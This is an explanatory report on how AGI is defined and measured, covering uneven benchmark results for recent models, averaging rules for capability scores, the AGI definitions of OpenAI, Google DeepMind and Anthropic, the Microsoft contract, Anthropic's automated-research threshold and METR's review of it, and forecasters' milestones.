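The idea spread after a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on most of the tasks, but on one task, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4, they got the right answer less often than those without AI. The researchers called the boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged frontier". *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026) credits the phrase to Ethan Mollick, who worked on the experiment. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder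 of OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence" after leading models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard for AGI is an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which excludes physical work and dealing with other people. He thinks Fable still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts.

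### Fields, pictures and repeated tries

An agent's ability can vary between fields of work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tested agents on professional tasks and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar strengths. Both scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, at roughly 55% to 85%, but below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suspect that training includes far more work resembling programming than specialised professional work. They also found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. The agent often wrote its own script where a professional would have used specialised software.

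Models also tend to be weaker at pictures than at text, and their abilities vary within vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, while overall accuracy varied much more between models. Astra was stronger than Qwen-3.8-Max overall but worse at perceiving colours. Before the researchers added Astra, eight models had three tries at each of 2,876 questions. All eight failed the same 461 questions on every try, so switching between models would not have helped with those.

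A model can even get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Users can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but they can't predict a random mistake.

### Astra's scores on four tests

OpenAI published scores for Astra on dozens of tests in September 2026. Four of them show how widely the percentages varied.

| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
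|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete long workflows on a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Produce professional work in 55 fields | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes across office applications | 41.4% |

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. According to *ShellBench* (2026), AutomationBench has 600 public workflows in 47 simulated applications. These workflows include deliberately misleading records, and the agent must obey business rules.

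These percentages depend heavily on how hard the designers made the tasks, so they can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

The tests also give credit in different ways. Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld 2.0 rises from 20.6% to 54.8% if partly finished tasks earn partial credit. Astra's 72.6% also includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without internet access, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 73% of the workflows. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned 64.7% of the marks but full marks on only 38.1% of the tasks. Many tasks there also have a basic check that the agent must pass to score anything. For example, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would hit something,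 even if the part would be nearly the right shape.

None of the four percentages compares Astra with people, so its lowest, 41.4% on AutomationBench, could be better or worse than an office worker's score. Astra had a large lead over earlier models on that test, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. Astra scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, at 57.2%, but Fable 5.1 beat it with 65.0%.

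OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort. Astra's four scores may therefore come from different settings, in which case no single version of Astra would match the whole profile. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against a similar mistake with the Navier–Stokes proof. A more capable internal model found that proof, so it isn't evidence of Astra's ability.

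A common scale makes it possible to compare a model's abilities in different fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used the Epoch Capabilities Index to give Astra 170 for mathematics, 164 for software engineering and 166 overall. The six-point difference between the two fields suggests real unevenness, since it is larger than Astra's four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the index compares models with one another, so it can't show whether either ability is above the human level.

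In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, averaging 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two newer models didn't meet the standard for an employee either, although they led the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

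### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

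The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure that allowed several tries, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably. Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

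Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Only 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, so models were about twice as likely to get these wrong as questions with text alone. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts. Mollick's view that simple errors are no longer the problem therefore fits text better than pictures.

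The exam doesn't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would measure how often one person answers every question in a family correctly.

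### How the scoring rule decides the verdict

Suppose a system scores 95% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth, and the AGI threshold is 80%. Its ordinary average is 86.5%, so it passes. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 76%, so it fails. If only the weakest domain counts, it scores 10%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average for the ten domains in their definition of AGI, so excellent mathematics can make up for a complete lack of long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes a family of averages that includes both the lenient rules and the strict ones:

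> M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one domain, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

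| Rule | Nine domains at 95%, one at 10% | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 86.5% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 76% | 16% |
| Fourati's measure | 73% | 24% |
| Harmonic mean | 51% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 10% | 0% |

(Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues report.)

GPT-5 scores low under the strict rules mostly because it gets zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%. Raising the memory score from zero to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean to roughly 55%.

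Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities, because with enough subdivisions almost anyone could get a zero on one of them. GPT-5 scored 60% for hearing because it was good at recognising speech. When Fourati takes a geometric mean of the separate hearing skills, the score falls almost to zero, because GPT-5 got nothing for rhythm or musical judgement.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which the model's strongest version scored about 18%. This is weak evidence, since percentages from different tests aren't comparable. For example, Astra has since scored 95% on the same puzzles, but that doesn't show that it is 95% of the way to AGI.

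A tester could instead count successes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks. According to AGI Society, they would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail any two tasks completely and still meet their threshold.

### Whether one gap disqualifies a system

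Fourati believes that a system with no long-term memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average score. But people can have gaps too and still be generally intelligent. A deaf mathematician with full marks in the other nine domains would have an ordinary average of 90% but, by Fourati's method, a geometric mean of only about 25%.

People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, as Fourati points out. A mathematician who also writes and reasons well will probably be good at many things nobody has tested. Machines have much less predictable ability profiles, so a high average is weaker evidence about their untested abilities.

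The mathematician can also use captions or an interpreter. Similarly, an agent that miscounts objects could use a counting program to help it do its work, though the program would not improve the model's own perception.

A strict rule is easier to defend when every step of a job has to succeed. Suppose a job has ten steps, each using a different ability, and treat a system's scores as independent chances of success. A system that scores 95% on nine steps and 10% on the other finishes the job only 6% of the time. A system that scores 86.5% on every step has the same arithmetic mean but finishes 23% of the time. The geometric mean is the right average here because raising it to the tenth power gives the chance of finishing.

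Changing how the work is done can remove most of the damage:

| Arrangement | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Nine steps at 95%, one at 10% | 6% |
| Somebody checks the weak step, and the system may try it up to ten times | 41% |
| A tool raises the weak step to 90% | 57% |
| A person does the weak step without mistakes | 63% |

OSWorld 2.0 shows the same problem. Agents completed almost none of the longest workflows, even when their partial scores were high. They usually handled individual actions well but forgot instructions, missed new messages, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their budget finding and fixing their own mistakes.

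Real failures aren't independent, however. Each workflow averages about 27 checkpoints. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 55% chance of passing each one, it would have finished almost no tasks, but it finished about a fifth of them. Its failures were concentrated in some tasks, so multiplying average success rates would greatly underestimate how many jobs it can complete.

A gap therefore matters most when many jobs need the missing ability and nothing can replace it. Mollick stops at "almost" for this kind of reason, since he finds weaknesses within many tasks rather than a few tasks that Fable can't do. An agent with no musical judgement could still do most office jobs, while one that forgot everything it learned last week would struggle in nearly all of them. If music and memory were both domains, every average in Fourati's family would penalise the two gaps equally, because the formula weights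 all domains equally.

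## How AI companies define AGI, and whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described the kind of machine they are trying to build. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") points out that the people who set these standards will also have to meet them. They know the technology best, but they gain from announcing success.

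### OpenAI's charter and its five levels

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" limit how much humans can help the system, a condition many definitions don't mention. The charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, how long the humans or the system may work, how much the system may cost or how often it may fail.

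"Most" could refer to jobs, working hours or pay. Counting hours gives a lot of weight to cleaning, cooking and care, where a system that exists only on a computer can do very little. Counting pay gives more weight to law, medicine and software. "Outperform" is also vague, because it doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against price. A translation program that makes twice as many mistakes as a professional for a thousandth of the price would be the better choice for a hotel's website but the worse choice for a treaty.

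The standard also moves as machines improve. Firms once employed rooms full of clerks to do arithmetic, but calculators made it almost free, so hardly anyone paid for it and people moved to work that calculators couldn't do. If that happened every time AI took over a task, people would always be better than machines at most paid work, however capable the machines became. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs at some date, such as the year of the charter.

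In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was tracking its progress towards AGI on a scale of five levels:

1. *Chatbots* hold conversations.
2. *Reasoners* solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. *Agents* can spend several days acting for a user.
4. *Innovators* can help to invent things.
5. *Organizations* can do the work of a whole organisation.

These levels include some of the conditions that the charter omits. Level 2 compares the system with a human who has no tools, which makes the human easier to beat, and level 3 specifies a length of time. But the scale sets no success rate, so an agent could meet level 3 by acting for several days and achieving nothing. AI systems also don't have to reach the levels in order, since they were helping to prove new theorems before they could reliably file an expense claim.

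### Google DeepMind's percentiles and profiles

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. They call a system general if it handles "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. A general system is an *emerging* AGI if it does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a *competent* AGI if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. The three higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging.

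"Skilled" excludes people who lack the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for instance, would compare the machine only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is clearer than "humans", but applying it requires results from people on the same tasks, which most AI benchmarks don't include. Morris and colleagues set no time limit. They leave open whether the machine may use tools and suggest that the answer could depend on the task. They argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern driver assistance, because that is what the car would replace.

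DeepMind's framework of March 2026, which Huxiu summarises, divides cognition into ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers compare a system with ordinary people on each one. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose ten domains, but they add up the scores, while DeepMind keeps them separate and sets no pass mark. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities where good tests were most lacking. It judged that leading models were better than most people at mathematics, remembering facts and recognising patterns, but worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and understanding social situations.

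Shane Legg, who worked on that framework, uses two thresholds of his own. *Minimal AGI* can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". *Full AGI* can do everything human minds are known to be capable of, including feats that only a few people have managed, such as devising a new theory of physics. In a 2025 interview, Legg suggested a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The system would first take a large set of tests with known human results. If it passed, a team would spend a few months looking for any ordinary mental task that it failed.

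The second stage makes Legg's standard strict because a single gap disqualifies a system. The gap has to be in something ordinary people can do, so a system could be hopeless at composing symphonies and still qualify as a minimal AGI. Legg's wording doesn't specify how long the system may take, which tools it may use, or whether one slip in a thousand tries counts as a failure.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

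Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" because "AGI" reminds him too much of science fiction. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and can use everything available to a remote worker, including sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It thinks and acts 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

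Amodei's definition has the most conditions of any of the companies' definitions. Giving a system more time or running more copies of it normally makes a threshold easier to reach, but Amodei makes speed and the number of copies part of the threshold. A system with a Nobel laureate's abilities that worked at human speed would therefore not qualify. The comparison with Nobel laureates is harder to apply, because the prize rewards a discovery and nobody has measured how laureates perform across most fields.

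None of the definitions gives a required success rate or says who may build the scaffold.

| Definition | People in the comparison | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's five levels | A person with a doctorate (level 2 only) | Several days (level 3 only) | None for the person at level 2; not stated for the machine |
| DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* | Percentiles of skilled adults | Not stated | Depends on the task |
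| DeepMind's 2026 framework | Ordinary people | Left to each test | Left to each test |
| Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legg's full AGI | The best that people have done | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Nobel Prize winners | Tasks of up to weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Everything a remote worker has |

### What AGI meant in the Microsoft contract

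For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI began as a non-profit with the mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone, but it needed far more money than donors would give. Huxiu recounts that Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and committed another $10 billion in January 2023, in return for a share of OpenAI's revenue and exclusive commercial rights to its models. But Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, a clause that would have kept AGI from becoming one company's property.

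The contract didn't make clear how anyone would recognise AGI. The 2023 agreement reportedly added a second trigger, which would take effect once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence, but it also depends on prices and competition. If two companies had identical models and one sold access at cost while the other charged ten times as much, only the second could reach $100 billion. A company could also reach it with a popular but narrow product.

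When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft announced that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel confirmed AGI.

The panel would have had to fill in the missing test conditions. If OpenAI had presented Astra, for instance, the panel would have had to choose which of its two scores on ARC Prize's games to count. OpenAI would have had a financial reason to argue for the higher score, and Microsoft for the lower.

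No panel ever had to make that decision about Astra. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the procedure for confirming it had not changed. In April they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates, so Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. Huxiu declines to infer a motive, since companies have many commercial reasons to change a contract. But the change meant that an OpenAI executive could announce AGI five months later without affecting Microsoft's licence or revenue share.

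### Thresholds that measure an effect

The $100 billion trigger measured something AI would bring about, not how it would do on a test. Anthropic has a threshold of this type in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. It isn't a definition of AGI, but it offers another way to tell when AI has become capable enough to matter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

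1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, and not faster growth in computing or other resources.

A threshold like this applies to research as the company actually does it, so it doesn't have to specify tools or scaffolds. A scaffold counts if it makes Claude a better research assistant, because capabilities then improve faster, but not if it only raises a benchmark score. The threshold doesn't have to account for the cost of compute separately either. Chips that run research agents aren't available for training new models, so a company that wasted them on useless agents would make slower progress.

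The drawback is that nobody can observe the effect directly, because testers can't rerun a year of Anthropic's research without AI the way they can rerun a benchmark without a tool. Someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

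The estimate depends a lot on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settled on roughly twice the old rate, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

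The second condition is even harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. On the central estimates, then, Anthropic falls short at 1.72 if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but comes very close at 1.9 if AI only has to be the main cause. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, METR compared the past year with a period already faster than normal, and the true ratio is higher.

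Asking researchers how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had a small sample and imprecise questions, and METR had previously found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

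### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work.

Models improve because developers use more computing and find better methods, and the two contributions to the growth rate add together. Suppose better methods normally supply a share f of progress. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve (1 + f)/f times as fast for the total growth rate to double. That is 3 times as fast if f is one half, and 2.5 times if f is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

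Finding better methods requires labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed, Cotra assumes that methods have improved 2 to 3 times as fast, so labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup to roughly 10 times by her estimate. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, although METR criticised this sort of evidence in May.

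A tenfold speed-up of this kind is worth more than having ten times as many employees. Cotra compares it to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. The estimate rests on several uncertain assumptions, but it shows why a factor of two is hard to reach. An assistant that doubled each researcher's output would fall well short of it.

### How Anthropic came to say it had met the threshold

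Anthropic changed its public position within three months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

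In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

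Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. This type of threshold would be awkward as a definition of AGI, because it measures a company with all its models, staff and computers, while people usually ask whether a particular system qualifies. An effect on the rate of progress also takes months to measure, so a company that waited for proof would learn that it had crossed the threshold some time after it did. Including expected progress gives an earlier warning but makes the result depend on a forecast.

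Outsiders cannot check much of this, whereas anyone with enough money can repeat a public benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broad conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, consider the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

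A company could meet such a threshold without building AGI, because a system that excelled only at machine learning research could double the pace of that research and still be useless to a lawyer. A general system might miss the threshold if the company had too few chips for experiments.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. According to a report quoted by Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman was asked if this was a formal declaration and replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".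 Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also considered it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt to its user. On this view, a notes file counts as part of the system, which Hendrycks and colleagues would dispute. A scaffold may even hold a good model back. Brockman said some instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written for earlier models made Astra perform worse.

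His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Time* that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. OpenAI doesn't claim in the main text of its announcement that Astra is AGI.

OpenAI's own results make it hard to treat Astra as the point where AGI began, even though that announcement calls it the world's most intelligent model. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. Someone who calls Astra an AGI because of its overall ability would have to say the same of Fable and very probably of Sol.

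Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X within a week of the launch that "AGI has arrived", as Kanchwala reports in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, adds that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents. His word alone is weak evidence, because Nvidia profits when its customers believe that more chips will bring more intelligence.

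ARC Prize, whose test gave Astra its most striking result, did not call Astra AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warned against treating a near-perfect score on its games as proof of AGI.

AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. To take many of them, Astra would need a body or have to hold a job. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the Employment Test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, machines have to do the jobs people are paid for. For some of the tests, including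 Turing's, the only evidence was about earlier GPT models.

One test on the list, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, addresses time. They designed it for agents that think at very different speeds, and it generates new environments as it runs. Few of the other proposals specify how long the machine may take. AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists, and that nobody had yet tested Astra directly on several of the abilities researchers consider important.

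A different objection to the September claims is that they came years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. He thinks people now often say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. If generality is all that counts, Astra clearly qualifies, but so do much weaker models that were unreliable even at simple tasks.

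### Whether Astra meets each definition

Astra doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people at most work. It has no body, so it can't do that if the total includes building, nursing and cooking. It probably falls short even if only computer work counts, since it didn't meet an employee's standard on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. The main condition the charter leaves unstated is which work counts. Speed and price could also change the answer for some jobs. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself but did it faster, and an employer might well consider that better.

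Astra meets the first four of OpenAI's five levels, but probably not the fifth. It can hold a conversation, and it scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which people with doctorates have scored roughly 70%. Huxiu reports that it worked as an agent for Ethan Mollick for days at a time. Among other things, it built a virtual Library of Alexandria with readable scrolls and competing accounts of the library's decline. Mollick had early access, and Huxiu cautions that nearly all the best examples come from people with early access or business ties to OpenAI.

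The evidence for level 4 is stronger because anyone can check a proof. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. There is no good evidence yet that Astra could run an organisation, as level 5 requires. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked together on a large scale, but they used a more capable model than Astra and had human managers. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened before Astra came out, so Astra might do better.

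Under DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, GPT-6 Astra qualifies as emerging AGI, but whether it qualifies as competent AGI has not been determined. Astra far exceeds an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. To be competent, it would have to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, and almost none of its published scores are percentiles. Determining whether it does would require a fixed list of tasks and results from skilled people with the same tools.

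DeepMind's newer framework has no pass mark, so it can't be used to decide whether Astra qualifies as AGI. The March assessment also predates Astra. Astra's results on the puzzle games suggest that it has improved at learning from new experience, one of the weaknesses DeepMind identified. But learning the rules of a game over a few hundred moves is much easier than learning a job over several months, and nobody has published a full profile of Astra on the ten abilities.

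GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI. Ordinary people can count mugs in a picture or follow a line through a diagram, but even GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, couldn't answer the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* correctly every time. A team with several months to look for gaps would almost certainly find some in the original Astra. Whether those gaps disqualify it depends on how reliable a system must be. If occasional slips are acceptable, the team would have to show that Astra fails more often than people do. Astra doesn't qualify as full AGI on any reading, since that requires everything the best human minds have done.

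Astra does not qualify as Anthropic's "powerful AI", though it meets several of Amodei's conditions. It can see a screen, use a mouse and keyboard, and ask for clarification. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which someone asked for a website to help them change careers. The previous model spent over 13 minutes building one without asking any questions, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to join.

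Astra doesn't meet Amodei's condition of working at 10 to 100 times human speed, at least for computer work. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. A skilled person needs a median of about 96 minutes for the full set of tasks, so Astra is roughly 2.4 times as fast, and it often leaves a task partly unfinished. It writes text much faster than a person, but Amodei's figure covers actions too. Whether Astra is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" depends on the field. It might beat most laureates at competition mathematics, but its score of 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a genetics test, gives no reason to think it would beat a laureate in medicine. Amodei's company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, so Astra would have been slightly early by that timetable.

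Nobody can yet judge Astra by its effect on research, because that would require OpenAI's rate of progress with and without it, and OpenAI hasn't published either figure. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. Fried reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, the first time OpenAI had relied on them in this way, so AI now helps to build AI at OpenAI too.

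## How forecasters split AGI into separate milestones

Forecasters need to explain how to check whether AGI has arrived, because somebody must eventually decide whether each forecast came true. A company can announce AGI without doing so. Some forecasters have predicted a single date for AGI and written detailed rules for judging its arrival, while others have replaced AGI with several milestones and forecast each one separately.

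### The rules on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set the easier standard in January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a harder one that August. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests. Longterm Wiki summarises the tests for the harder question.

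| Question | What the system must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Text only |
| Weak | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | None |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Sees only images of the pages; fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
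| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Screen images and standard controls; less than 100 hours of play |
| Strong | Pass a Turing test with judges who ask difficult questions | Two hours; text, images and audio |
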